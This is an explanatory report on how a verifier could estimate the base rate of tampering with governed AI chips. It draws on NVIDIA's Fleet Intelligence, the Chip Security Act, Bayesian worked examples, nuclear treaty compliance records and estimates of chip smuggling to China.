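# Estimating how often governed AI chips are tampered with when no record exists

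## What has to be estimated, and why there is no record

AI chips are the processors that train and run artificial intelligence systems. Most of those in large data centers are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the American company NVIDIA designs most of them. The United States restricts which countries and buyers may have the most advanced AI chips. Lawmakers and researchers have proposed that the chips themselves help enforce these restrictions, for example by reporting their approximate location or by running only with a valid license.

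A *governed chip* is an AI chip with a safeguard that reports or limits its location, configuration or use under a rule or agreement. The *operator* is the company or state body that holds and runs the chips. The *verifier* is the body that checks whether operators comply, which could be a government agency or, under a treaty, an international inspectorate.

A verifier will eventually receive a reading that looks wrong, perhaps because a chip has stopped reporting or its software does not match the approved version, and will have to judge whether somebody did this on purpose. The judgment depends partly on the reading and partly on how common tampering is among governed chips. The *prior*, or *base rate*, is the probability of tampering that the verifier assigns before it sees the evidence on a particular chip or operator. Doctors and insurers usually estimate this kind of probability by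 counting past cases. Nobody has published a count for governed chips, and so far there has been very little to count.

### Tampering, diversion and faults

*Tampering* means deliberately altering a governed chip, its firmware (the low-level software stored on the device), its enclosure or its reports to defeat the safeguard. A tamperer might change the reporting software, interfere with the hardware, or feed the verifier false information. A draft amendment of June 28, 2026, in the papers of the US House Rules Committee (2026), similarly lists "efforts to disable, spoof, falsify, manipulate, mislead, or circumvent chip security mechanisms". The draft also covers attempts, so a count under its wording could exceed the number of chips actually altered.

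*Diversion* is the separate offense of moving controlled chips to a buyer or country not allowed to have them. A smuggler who ships a server across a border and never connects it to any reporting service has diverted the chips without tampering with them. An operator can also tamper with a chip that never leaves its approved building, for instance to get around a limit on how it may use the chip.

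Faults and accidents are not tampering, but they can produce the same readings. Location checks are one example. The TRT World article *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described a method that approximates a chip's position from communication delays between the chip and servers that NVIDIA runs. No signal travels faster than light, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means that the chip is within 1,500 kilometers of the server. A slow reply narrows down the location much less, because the chip may be on another continent or nearby behind a congested network link.

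Software checks have the same weakness. If a chip's firmware differs from the approved version, the owner may have tampered with it, a technician may have loaded the wrong file, or an update may have failed halfway. NVIDIA's (2026) post introducing its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, lists many problems that arise in large fleets without malice: misconfigured drivers, memory errors, failing links between chips, and servers whose drivers, firmware and start-up settings have become inconsistent. NVIDIA wrote the list for maintenance engineers, but a verifier could use much of it as a list of innocent explanations for failed checks.

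### What is in use at the end of 2026

Fleet Intelligence is the nearest thing to a governed-chip system in wide use. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent sends data on temperature, power, errors and configuration to a cloud service that NVIDIA manages. NVIDIA presented the tool in December 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026. On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA said that the tool covered over 100,000 data-center GPUs. The company also announced that it would require "neocloud" providers outside the United States to use the tool. These firms specialize in renting out AI computing power, and the tool is meant to let them verify the identity and location of their hardware when the US Commerce Department audits them.

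The figure of 100,000 overstates the number of governed chips. Before the announcement, participation was voluntary except for Southeast Asian providers that wanted official partner status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Many, and probably most, of the 100,000 GPUs therefore carry monitoring software because their owners find it useful, without any rule requiring it. The new requirement will change that, but TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reported that NVIDIA had given neither a starting date nor the exact method for checking location during an audit. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no disclosed penalty for operators that fail to comply.

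The safeguard is also weaker on older hardware. TecnoAndroid reported that the agent runs on three generations of NVIDIA chips (Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin), but that only the newer two support *attestation*, a cryptographic check that the components are genuine and their configuration intact. The verifier therefore has less information about a Hopper chip, so a suspicious reading from one is weaker evidence of tampering than the same reading from a newer chip.

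The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would go further by directing the Commerce Department to require security mechanisms for advanced AI chips that go abroad. On December 3, 2026, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to put the bill into the annual defense package, the National Defense Authorization Act. The report relies on people who spoke anonymously about private negotiations. The final text had not yet been released, and Congress had not voted on it, although the defense package has passed every year for half a century.

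Passing the Chip Security Act would not necessarily put a safeguard on every exported chip. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) summarizes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026. It lists possible mechanisms, including on-site audits, location trackers and legal attestations (signed declarations by a company, not the cryptographic kind). Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, disclaims any legal expertise but quotes the committee's text at length, and reads it as letting the Commerce Department choose among the options. If the department chose audits and signed declarations, the law would create inspections and paperwork but few governed chips. The industry would prefer to avoid mechanisms on the chip, which the Semiconductor Industry Association called "new, untested, and potentially infeasible"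 in its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026).

The bill is also limited to locating chips. According to Infobae, citing MIT Technology Review, it would not let anyone switch off a chip found in the wrong country. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, has said he will propose a stricter scheme in 2027 that would require each advanced processor to verify a license before connecting. That requirement would give operators a different reason to tamper, because defeating the license check would make a useless chip work again rather than just hide its location.

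### Why nobody can count the cases

The population of governed chips is small and young. Even if every GPU under Fleet Intelligence counted as governed, operators would have had about a year to tamper with it, and most of them about six months. Operators that volunteer to install monitoring software to keep their servers healthy also have little reason to sabotage it, so a year without tampering among them would be almost no evidence about operators required to install it. Legislation will not lengthen this history quickly. The committee text that Rehman quotes gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the first mechanisms, which could mean December 2027. By Rehman's reading of the deadlines, stronger ones could follow as much as four years after enactment.

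Successful tampering leaves the readings looking normal, so a list of known incidents includes only the attempts that failed to stay hidden. The share of all violations that are ever discovered is the *discovery rate*. For governed chips, both this rate and the tampering rate are unknown. Three known cases could be the total, or there could be three hundred cases and a discovery rate of 1%, and a list with no cases is just as hard to interpret.

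One recent case of chip diversion came to light through news reporting. *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*, an article on Lowyat.NET, reports that Bloomberg journalists found NVIDIA Blackwell hardware in a Shanghai data center. The server maker Gigabyte then confirmed that it had originally shipped the machines to a customer in Malaysia. The article does not mention any safeguard on the chips playing a part in the discovery.

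Finally, whoever discovers a case may keep it private. An operator that finds an employee interfering with its chips has commercial reasons not to disclose it, and NVIDIA, as Tom's Hardware noted, does not automatically receive location data from every customer. The committee's version of the Chip Security Act would require companies to tell the Commerce Department when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, including when there is evidence of tampering. Under the June draft from the House Rules Committee, the department's rule "may include" such a duty. Both versions give companies reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism first. This is sensible because many failures will be faults, but it lets the company under suspicion make the first judgment about whether a failure was a fault or tampering. The reports would go to a government office, and a statistician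 outside it might never see them. Published penalties would reveal few of the missing cases, because the Congressional Budget Office expects the bill to expose very few additional people and firms to penalties.

### From a suspicious reading to a probability

Bayes' rule is the rule for combining a prior with new evidence. It is easiest to follow by counting chips, so imagine a fleet of 1,000,000 governed chips (all figures in this example are invented). Operators have tampered with 1 chip in 10,000, which makes 100 tampered chips and 999,900 clean ones. Once a year the verifier tests every chip. The test has a *detection probability* of 92%, meaning it flags 92% of tampered chips, and a *false alarm rate* of 0.5%, meaning it flags 0.5% of clean ones.

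The test therefore flags 92 of the 100 tampered chips. It also flags 0.5% of 999,900 clean chips, or about 5,000. The verifier receives some 5,092 alarms, of which 92 are right:

92 ÷ (92 + 5,000) ≈ 1.8%

This 1.8% is the *posterior*, the probability of tampering after the verifier has taken the evidence into account. A test can detect more than nine in ten tampered chips and wrongly flag only one clean chip in 200, yet about 98 in 100 of its alarms will be false. Clean chips outnumber tampered ones by almost 10,000 to 1, so the test flags far more clean chips than tampered ones.

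In symbols, write T for tampering and A for an alarm:

P(T given A) = P(A given T) × P(T) ÷ [P(A given T) × P(T) + P(A given not T) × P(not T)]

The same rule is shorter in odds. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable a reading is if the chip was tampered with than if it was not, here 0.92 ÷ 0.005 = 184. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the posterior odds, so prior odds of 1 to 9,999 become about 1 to 54, which is 1.8% again. The odds form separates the strength of the evidence (184, the same for every chip that takes the test) from the prior odds, which the test cannot provide.

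With the same invented test, the meaning of an alarm changes a great deal as the prior changes:

| Share of chips tampered with | True alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 9 | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92 | 5,000 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 920 | 4,995 | 16% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,200 | 4,950 | 65% |

A verifier can estimate two of the three inputs to this calculation before any real incident. It can estimate the detection probability by having its own engineers tamper with chips and then running the test, though it will learn only about the methods they think of. It can estimate the false alarm rate by running the test on chips it knows to be clean, and it can gather this data quickly. NVIDIA, for example, says it drew on its own fleet of hundreds of thousands of GPUs in designing Fleet Intelligence. The verifier can't measure the third input,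 the prior, in a laboratory because it depends on what operators choose to do.

The verifier also cannot infer the prior from the number of alarms, because most alarms come from faults. In the invented fleet, a tampering rate of 1 in 10,000 yields about 5,092 alarms and a rate of 1 in 100,000 yields about 5,009, a difference of 83. If the verifier believes the false alarm rate is 0.5% and it is really 0.52%, there will be about 200 more alarms than the verifier expects.

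Testing a flagged chip again adds less evidence than the first test, because the same fault can trigger both alarms. A misconfigured driver that trips the test once will trip it again. If the second alarm were independent of the first, it would multiply the odds of tampering by another 184 and raise the posterior to 77%. The verifier learns more from a check that can fail for different reasons, such as sending an inspector to look at the server. Inspections cost money, and how strong a reading must be to count as an alarm (the *alarm threshold*) depends on the consequences of false alarms and missed tampering.

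### A rate needs a unit and a period

So far, "1 in 10,000" has meant 1 chip in 10,000. But operators decide whether to tamper, and an operator that has made the effort to defeat a safeguard will probably do it on more than one chip. A more realistic model therefore has two levels. The *operator rate*, q, is the probability that a given operator tampers with at least one of its chips in a stated period. The *affected share*, f, is the fraction of a tampering operator's chips that it tampers with.

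Suppose the invented fleet belongs to 50 operators with 20,000 chips each. Let q be 2% a year and f be 0.5%, so that an operator that tampers does so with 100 of its chips. Then q × f is 0.02 × 0.005, or 1 chip in 10,000, as before. But if the operators decide independently, the chance that at least one tampers during the year is 64%, because the chance that all 50 stay honest is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%.

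A verifier could truthfully report both a tampering rate of 0.01% and a 64% chance of a violation for the same fleet in the same year. The average of 100 tampered chips is also misleading on its own, because about a third of years have none, about another third have one operator with 100, and in the rest two or more operators tamper with chips.

Under the two-level model, one discovery also changes the estimate for an operator's other chips. Once the verifier confirms that an operator has tampered with one chip, it knows that the operator tampers, and the estimated rate for the other chips rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 200. Among that operator's 20,000 chips, the same test now yields 92 true alarms and about 100 false ones, so the share of alarms that are correct rises from 1.8% to 48%.

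Other pairs of q and f produce the same chip rate and a quite different world. All three rows of this table, again with invented figures, average out at 1 tampered chip in 10,000:

| Operator rate (q), per year | Affected share (f) | Chance that at least one of 50 operators tampers | Rate for an operator's other chips after one confirmed case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.05% (10 chips) | over 99.9% | about 1 in 2,000 |
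| 2% | 0.5% (100 chips) | 64% | about 1 in 200 |
| 0.02% | 50% (10,000 chips) | 1% | about 1 in 2 |

Which row is true matters a good deal to policy, because ten scattered chips may be a nuisance, while 10,000 in the hands of one operator could be enough for a serious AI project. The figure "1 in 10,000" alone does not rule out any of the rows.

The model still oversimplifies in at least two ways. It treats q as known, but a real verifier that confirmed one case would also wonder whether it had set q too low for every operator, especially if the operators shared suppliers or technicians. The model also spreads false alarms evenly, although faults cluster, as tampering does. An operator that installs a bad driver across a whole data center may set off thousands of alarms in one night, so a burst of alarms from a single operator could indicate either organized tampering or a botched update.

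The period matters as much as the unit. An operator rate of 2% a year becomes 9.6% over five years if each year is independent of the last, and the chance that at least one of the 50 operators tampers in that time is over 99%. The number of chips that operators newly tamper with in a year also differs from the number in a tampered state on a given day. If operators tamper with 1 chip in 10,000 each year and every case goes unnoticed for three years, about 3 in 10,000 chips are in that state at any moment. A test examines the chip's present state, so the larger figure belongs in Bayes' rule. In the invented fleet, each case is assumed to last exactly one year, which makes the two figures equal.

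False alarm rates also need to be stated with the period they cover. At a rate of 0.5% per test, testing a million untampered chips once a year means 5,000 false alarms a year, while testing them weekly could mean 260,000.

For a governed fleet, a verifier has to estimate an operator rate over a stated period and an affected share. It has four main ways to proceed without a record. It can infer the rate from comparable cheating, such as violations of arms control treaties, evasion of export controls or tampering with other regulated devices. It can derive the rate from incentives, by working out what an operator stands to gain from tampering and to lose if caught. It can ask experts for their estimates and combine the answers. Or it can set the alarm without a rate, for example by limiting false alarms to the number it can investigate.

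## Inferring the rate from cheating on arms control treaties

Forecasters who have no record of an event often estimate its frequency from a *reference class*, a set of similar past cases. If countries sign an agreement on AI chips, the obvious reference class is how states have behaved under arms control treaties. These treaties restrict things that governments believe their security depends on, so governments are strongly tempted to cheat, and they can use secrecy laws and intelligence services to hide it. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, adds that both kinds of agreement have to restrict companies as well as governments, protect sensitive information, and track dual-use equipment across a whole country. Arms control also has a long record, and South Africa, Libya and other states have since disclosed programs they once hid.

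The most useful data come from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. The treaty recognizes five nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China). Its other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and agree to *safeguards*, which are inspections and accounting checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

### From nine violators to a yearly rate

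In *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions*, Kaplow counts 16 states, besides the five recognized nuclear powers, that had an active nuclear weapons program at some point between 1968 and 2010. Nine of them belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for at least part of that time. Of those nine, only North Korea went on to acquire a weapon. It left the treaty in 2003 and conducted its first nuclear test in 2006.

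The Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50* puts the number of members without nuclear weapons at 185, so nine programs mean that about 4.9% of these members cheated at some time in 43 years. A yearly rate is calculated per member-year, which is one state's membership for one year. Kaplow's simplest statistical model includes 5,662 member-years. Nine programs in 5,662 member-years is 0.16% a year, or one new violator for every 629 member-years.

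That figure counts each program once, although most programs ran for years. Kaplow dates Syria's from 2001 to 2007 and Libya's from 1970 to 2003. The operator rate, q, should also include operators that started tampering in an earlier year and are still doing it, so the better comparison is the share of member-years with a program running. If we assume the nine programs ran for an average of ten years each while their countries were in the treaty, they cover 90 member-years and the rate rises to 1.6%.

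Most members could not have built a bomb even if they had wanted to. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that "dozens of states" have the money, science and technology to build one. If 40 states are capable (again an assumption), nearly a quarter of them cheated.

| What the rate counts | Calculation | Result |
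|---|---|---|
| Members that ever had a program | 9 of 185 | 4.9% over 43 years |
| New programs per member-year | 9 of 5,662 | 0.16% a year |
| Member-years with a program running, at 10 years each | 90 of 5,662 | 1.6% a year |
| Capable states that ever had a program, if 40 are capable | 9 of 40 | 22.5% over 43 years |
| Capable state-years with a program running | 90 of 1,720 | 5.2% a year |

The same nine violators therefore give yearly rates that differ by a factor of more than 30. The last row is probably the best guide for governed chips. If a state with no reactors, uranium or nuclear engineers complies, that is little evidence about temptation. Every operator of governed chips, by contrast, has the chips in its own buildings, even if it lacks the skill to defeat a good safeguard. The rate in the last row may still be too high, because some of the nine may not have been among the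 capable states when they started cheating.

Disagreement over how many members pursued weapons matters less. Baker cites a count of seven, two fewer than Kaplow's, and the two left out appear to be Romania and Taiwan. Using seven would lower every rate in the table by about a fifth.

These rates are averages over four decades, and violations may come in waves. Kaplow argues that states comply partly because they expect others to, so each new violator makes another more likely. In his simplest model, a net rise of one violator over three years is associated with roughly double the odds that a given member has a weapons program (the coefficient is 0.697, and e^0.697 ≈ 2). His measure appears to include the state's own program, which would exaggerate the link. The history loosely fits his argument: several members started programs in the uncertain 1970s, and no country started one in the 1990s,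 after a run of public successes for the treaty. A later book chapter, *Compliance* (2022), develops the same argument, with Japan's repeated reconsideration of nuclear weapons as the main example. If chip operators behave similarly, q could stay low for years and then climb after the first few exposures, and the two-level model's assumption that operators decide independently would be wrong.

### How long discovery took

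The nine are only the members whose programs became known, so the true rate depends on how many others stayed hidden. Baker reviewed how well inspection systems have performed under nuclear nonproliferation treaties, nuclear arms limits between the United States and Russia, and bans on nuclear testing. For each type of agreement, the strongest system in wide use has had no known major failure. For example, the international network of test-ban sensors detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests.

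These systems have faced few attempts to beat them. The strongest version of IAEA safeguards includes an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors investigate sites a state has not declared. Baker calls the protocols "nearly untested" against secret weapons work, because Iran is the only state known to have pursued a program under one. Inspectors found uranium particles at three suspect Iranian sites, but it is unclear how long after the activity they found them. For 2021, the IAEA was also still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with both a standard agreement and a protocol had undeclared nuclear activity. The proportion was about the same before the pandemic.

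The older safeguards, without the protocol, did much worse. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities that inspectors missed. Iraq did some of its weapons work in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited, and the program came to light only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. Syria began building a reactor in 2001, and the outside world learned of it when Israel bombed the site in 2007. In 2003, Libya disclosed its program, 33 years after the starting date that Kaplow uses.

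Biological weapons are easier to hide because producing them takes less space and less distinctive equipment. According to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), Iraq concealed most of its biological program for years after the Gulf War. International inspectors were in the country, but the breakthrough came by chance when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute.

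US intelligence later raised a false alarm about Iraq, concluding in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that it was still pursuing the nuclear, chemical and biological programs it had suspended by 1996. Coe and Vaynman report that this conclusion rested almost entirely on presumption. Because Iraq had hidden its earlier work so well, the lack of direct evidence did not surprise analysts. In Bayesian terms, they had a high prior that Iraq was cheating and thought they were unlikely to detect it, so finding nothing barely changed their minds.

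Large objects are harder to hide. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 required the United States and the Soviet Union to place new early-warning radars on the edge of their territory, facing outward, so that the radars could not guide a nationwide missile defense. The Soviet Union built one near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, write that the United States detected the construction in the early 1980s and raised it in the two countries' joint commission in 1983. American intelligence therefore caught the violation before the radar was finished, although its military value was doubtful. The Soviet Union eventually admitted the violation.

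Chip tampering is more like the biological case. Satellites cannot detect altered firmware, so a verifier that relied on outside intelligence might wait years for a defector to reveal it. Safeguards on the chip could shorten that delay if they work, but how often they would detect tampering is also unknown.

Baker reports that no state has tried to remove a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards in the about 50 years they have existed. This finding matters more for tampering than the delays do. The known cheaters mostly built secret facilities instead. Removing material from an inspected facility is the closest nuclear equivalent of tampering with a governed chip, while building a secret facility is closer to filling an undeclared data center with smuggled chips. A state could therefore seriously violate a chip agreement without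 tampering with any governed chips.

### States choose which treaties to sign

Treaty members are not a random sample of states. Coe and Vaynman model a bargain between one state that might arm in secret and another that monitors it. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, the first state has no reason to cheat secretly if:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring exposes an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the other side can offer for compliance. G is how much better off the cheater is when newly armed than when caught and punished, and k is the cost of arming. The left side is the reward a cheater expects to lose, since both success and detection end the deal. The right side is what it expects to gain. When G is large and τ is small, the condition fails and the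 two states do not sign a treaty.

Monitoring also has an upper limit in the model, because inspectors who see enough to catch cheating may learn enough to plan an attack. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which spies could count, but failed to limit armies and air forces, which would have required inspections. Because they never agreed to limit air forces, the record contains no cases of cheating on such an agreement.

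The Non-Proliferation Treaty has the same selection effect. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons. Seven of the 16 programs in Kaplow's count belonged to states that were outside the treaty throughout. Podvig and Woolf similarly argue that some US-Soviet agreements simply confirmed choices about nuclear forces that both sides would probably have made anyway. Compliance with those agreements is therefore weak evidence of how states behave when they want to exceed a limit.

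The comparison is reasonable for a negotiated treaty on AI chips, because states that expected to cheat, or expected others to get away with it, would stay out, and the members would resemble those of earlier treaties. This argument does not apply to safeguards that a government or manufacturer imposes, such as those the Chip Security Act could require or NVIDIA's monitoring requirement for cloud providers outside the United States. Operators can refuse these safeguards only by going without the chips, so the governed population will include some who would never have volunteered. For them, a rate from treaty members is probably too low.

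Kaplow's second defense is that the treaty changed states' behavior as well as sorting them. In his models, members were less likely to seek weapons when a larger share of the membership accepted full safeguards, after he controlled for wealth, nuclear technology, recent wars, rivals' programs and alliances. He takes this as evidence that the treaty restrains its members. The finding is a correlation, and inspections and membership were growing over the same decades for other reasons. If he is right, though, a verifier should use the treaty's low rate only where inspections will be about as strong as the IAEA's became.

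Peh and Park (2026), in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, argue that an exposed violator should not always count as a failure of the treaty, because exposing violators is one purpose of inspections. In its first inspections in North Korea, the IAEA found that the country had processed more plutonium than it had declared. The better inspections are at exposing cheating, the closer the count of nine known violators is to the real total. But Peh and Park concede that detection failed in Iraq before 1991, and Baker's list of missed facilities suggests that Iraq was not an isolated case.

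Baker gives another reason to think that few nuclear programs remain secret: states want nuclear weapons largely for deterrence and prestige, and a secret weapon provides neither. This argument does not apply to governed chips, because an operator that has defeated a safeguard wants the computing power. It would gain nothing by announcing its success and would lose the chips.

### What governments count and what they conceal

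Even a government that detects a violation may keep quiet about it. Carnegie and Carson (2018), in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, used declassified American documents to study how the United States handled intelligence about other countries' nuclear programs. They found that the United States concealed what it knew about the programs in Israel, Pakistan, India, South Africa and, before 1990, Iraq, and publicized the others.

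Their explanation is that exposure can spread cheating. If pressure will not stop the violator, publicity may only lead its neighbors to arm and show everyone else that the rule is weaker than they thought. By 1969 the United States had concluded that Israel had a nuclear weapon and would not give it up. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". American officials also expected pressure on Brazil to fail, but they saw little risk that other countries would start their own programs in response, and they did not hide Brazil's program.

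Kaplow's count now includes all five concealed programs, so concealment only delayed their entry. A count based on public statements at the time would have been lower, and today's count still omits programs that governments continue to conceal. The correction to the count of nine may be small, because Carnegie and Carson deliberately include states outside the treaty, and only Iraq, of the five, was a member while its program ran. Under a chip agreement, a government acting as verifier may have a better estimate than any outside researcher, and may have reasons not to share it, especially if the tampering operator belongs to an ally.

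The estimated rate depends even more on what counts as a violation than on concealment. Kaplow counts only weapons programs and leaves out lapses such as giving late notice of a new facility. The treaty gives new members 18 months to bring a safeguards agreement into force, but in 1995 only 55% of members had one. Some of the other 45% had joined too recently to be late, and the five nuclear powers were not required to have one. But if even half of that 45% were overdue, more than a fifth of members were in breach of the treaty. By Kaplow's account, no more than a handful were seeking a bomb at the time.

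Politics affects which violations become prominent. The Reagan administration publicized its accusation about the Krasnoyarsk radar shortly after announcing the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile defense plan that was incompatible with the treaty. Podvig and Woolf note that the accusation helped the administration answer critics of the plan. The violation was real, but a database of public accusations would partly reflect when governments found it useful to accuse each other. A verifier estimating the tampering rate for governed chips has to exclude late reports and failed updates, or it will overstate the rate many times over.

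### What the record supports for a state operator

Under the assumptions in the table, a capable state bound by a nuclear treaty was seriously cheating in perhaps 5% of years. If half of all cheating stayed secret, the figure would be about 10%. That factor of two is a guess, since nobody can count undiscovered programs. But a much larger factor would imply dozens of secret weapons programs that no defector, archive or test has publicly revealed.

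The rate for tampering alone should be lower, because states that cheated on nuclear treaties avoided the inspected facilities. How much lower depends on whether the state has another source of computing power. A state that can smuggle chips or make its own has little reason to tamper with governed ones, so a rate of about 0.2% a year or less would fit the nuclear experience. The upper part of the range is more appropriate for a state that can get advanced chips only with safeguards attached. The treaty record therefore supports an operator rate of roughly 0.2% to 10% a year for a state that has joined a chip agreement by choice.

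This range is too wide to be much use by itself. Suppose each of the 50 operators in the invented fleet of a million chips is a state that decides independently whether to tamper. The chance that at least one tampers in a given year is about 10% if the annual rate is 0.2%, and over 99% if the rate is 10%.

The record is even less useful for estimating the share of chips affected. Researchers code a weapons program only as present or absent. The cheaters also worked mostly outside the inspected facilities, so the share of inspected material they took was close to zero. Nuclear cheating has a natural scale because a bomb needs a minimum amount of material. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, though critics think a much smaller amount would be enough for a bomb. AI chips have no such minimum, and the number an operator needs depends on what it wants to do with them.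 A dataset like Kaplow's would record a single violation for a state that tampered with 100 chips to hide a modest experiment, and also for one that tampered with 10,000 to train a large model in secret.

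## Inferring the rate from evasion of chip export controls

The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers have kept moving them there. The smuggling record has clear advantages over arms control as a guide to tampering with governed chips. It involves the same hardware and many of the same companies, including the kind of overseas cloud provider that NVIDIA plans to monitor. The buyers pay well above list price for computing power that the rules deny them, which is also what many tamperers would want. The companies never volunteered for the restrictions, so the record avoids the selection problem with treaty members, who chose to join. Investigators also count chips and dollars, so the record can help estimate the share of chips affected.

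The main weakness of this record is that it covers diversion rather than tampering. Very few of the smuggled chips can have carried a safeguard, so the smugglers had almost nothing to tamper with. A verifier using this record has to estimate how many chips smugglers diverted, including those nobody noticed, and then judge how many of the smugglers would have tampered with a safeguard if their chips had carried one.

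### Epoch AI's estimate

The most detailed public estimate is in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI. It estimates that smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An *H100-equivalent* is the computing capacity of one NVIDIA H100 chip, measured in 8-bit operations per second. The unit allows different chips to be counted together, with an older A100 counting as about a third of an H100 and a newer B200 as about two and a half.

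The calculation starts from public allegations. Epoch AI collected cases from indictments and news investigations covering 2024 and 2025, and left out attempts known to have failed. The 12 cases total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Almost 90% of that comes from two cases: a scheme linked to the American server maker Supermicro (about 141,000) and chips missing from the Singaporean cloud provider Megaspeed (about 111,000). The other ten cases range from six chips to about 10,000.

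Epoch AI then allows for allegations that are false or exaggerated. It assumes that between half and all of the servers in the Supermicro case reached China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. It also assumes that reports in general are about 80% accurate. To account for smuggling that nobody has discovered, it divides by a discovery rate of about 25%. With midpoints for the uncertain values, the calculation is short enough to do by hand:

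(0.75 × 141,000 + 0.5 × 111,000 + 30,000) × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000

Epoch AI's own version is a simulation that repeatedly draws each uncertain value at random. Its median is somewhat lower, about 530,000, with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

A separate estimate of the same quantity is based on sellers in the Chinese market. In 2024, Wall Street Journal reporters found more than 70 distributors of restricted chips, and the New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell them. Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year (204 to 12,000). It allows for larger sellers between April and July 2025, when the United States also restricted the H20, a chip that NVIDIA had designed to comply with earlier rules. It also assumes that about 18% of smuggled chips bypass these dealers. The median estimate is 700,000, with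 a 90% interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The headline figure of 660,000 comes from averaging random draws from the two estimates, with more weight on the one based on allegations. Averaging narrows the interval, which is justified only if the errors in the two estimates have different causes. Both estimates rely partly on the same journalism, and five cases appear in both sets of evidence, so the published interval is probably too narrow.

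Epoch AI puts 660,000 H100-equivalents at about 3% of the world's stock of AI computing power and roughly a third of China's.

### How much depends on the discovery rate

Repeating the hand calculation with other discovery rates shows how sensitive the total is:

| Assumed discovery rate | Implied total (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

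The hand calculation varies only the discovery rate, yet its totals at 10% and 80% nearly match the ends of Epoch AI's interval for the allegations. Most of the uncertainty on this side of the model therefore comes from the discovery rate.

Epoch AI is also inconsistent about the range. Its main text gives a 90% interval of 10% to 80%, while a footnote gives 10% to 60%. The central estimate hardly changes, because the two medians are almost identical (25% and 24.5%). The low end of the hand calculation changes more, from 190,000 to 255,000.

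Figures for tax evasion (25% detected) and corporate fraud (33%) influenced Epoch AI's choice. Epoch AI argues that chip smuggling is easier to discover than some other kinds of illicit trade, because catching a repeat offender can expose earlier shipments. The argument is good when applied to large schemes, which leave years of purchase orders and bank transfers, but weaker for a dealer who sells a few dozen chips and disappears.

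Assuming the same discovery rate for schemes of every size could therefore misrepresent who the smugglers are. Suppose that half of large schemes are discovered but only a tenth of small ones (both figures are invented). The same allegations then imply about 500,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, close to Epoch AI's median. But small smugglers now account for nearly half of the total, compared with about 16% under a single rate of 25%. A verifier would face many violators with a few chips each, as well as a few violators with thousands.

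Discovery also takes time. David Rybicki, a lawyer who works on export enforcement, says in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) that most investigations take years and that current ones may not lead to charges for several more. The list of allegations for 2025 will probably keep growing, so the share discovered so far is probably lower than the share that will eventually be discovered.

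Tax authorities can audit taxpayers at random to learn how much evasion they normally miss, and sports researchers can survey athletes anonymously about doping. Nobody has published anything equivalent for AI chips, so Epoch AI had to use a discovery rate from other offenses.

### Other estimates and NVIDIA's position

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published an earlier estimate in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). Its median is about 140,000 chips smuggled to China in 2024, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS simulated two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers and send them to China. In the other, real cloud providers act as fronts, buying in bulk and re-exporting some of the chips. CNAS also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese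 marketplaces, which implied a total stock of about 100,000 H100s, but it warned that these data were probably unreliable.

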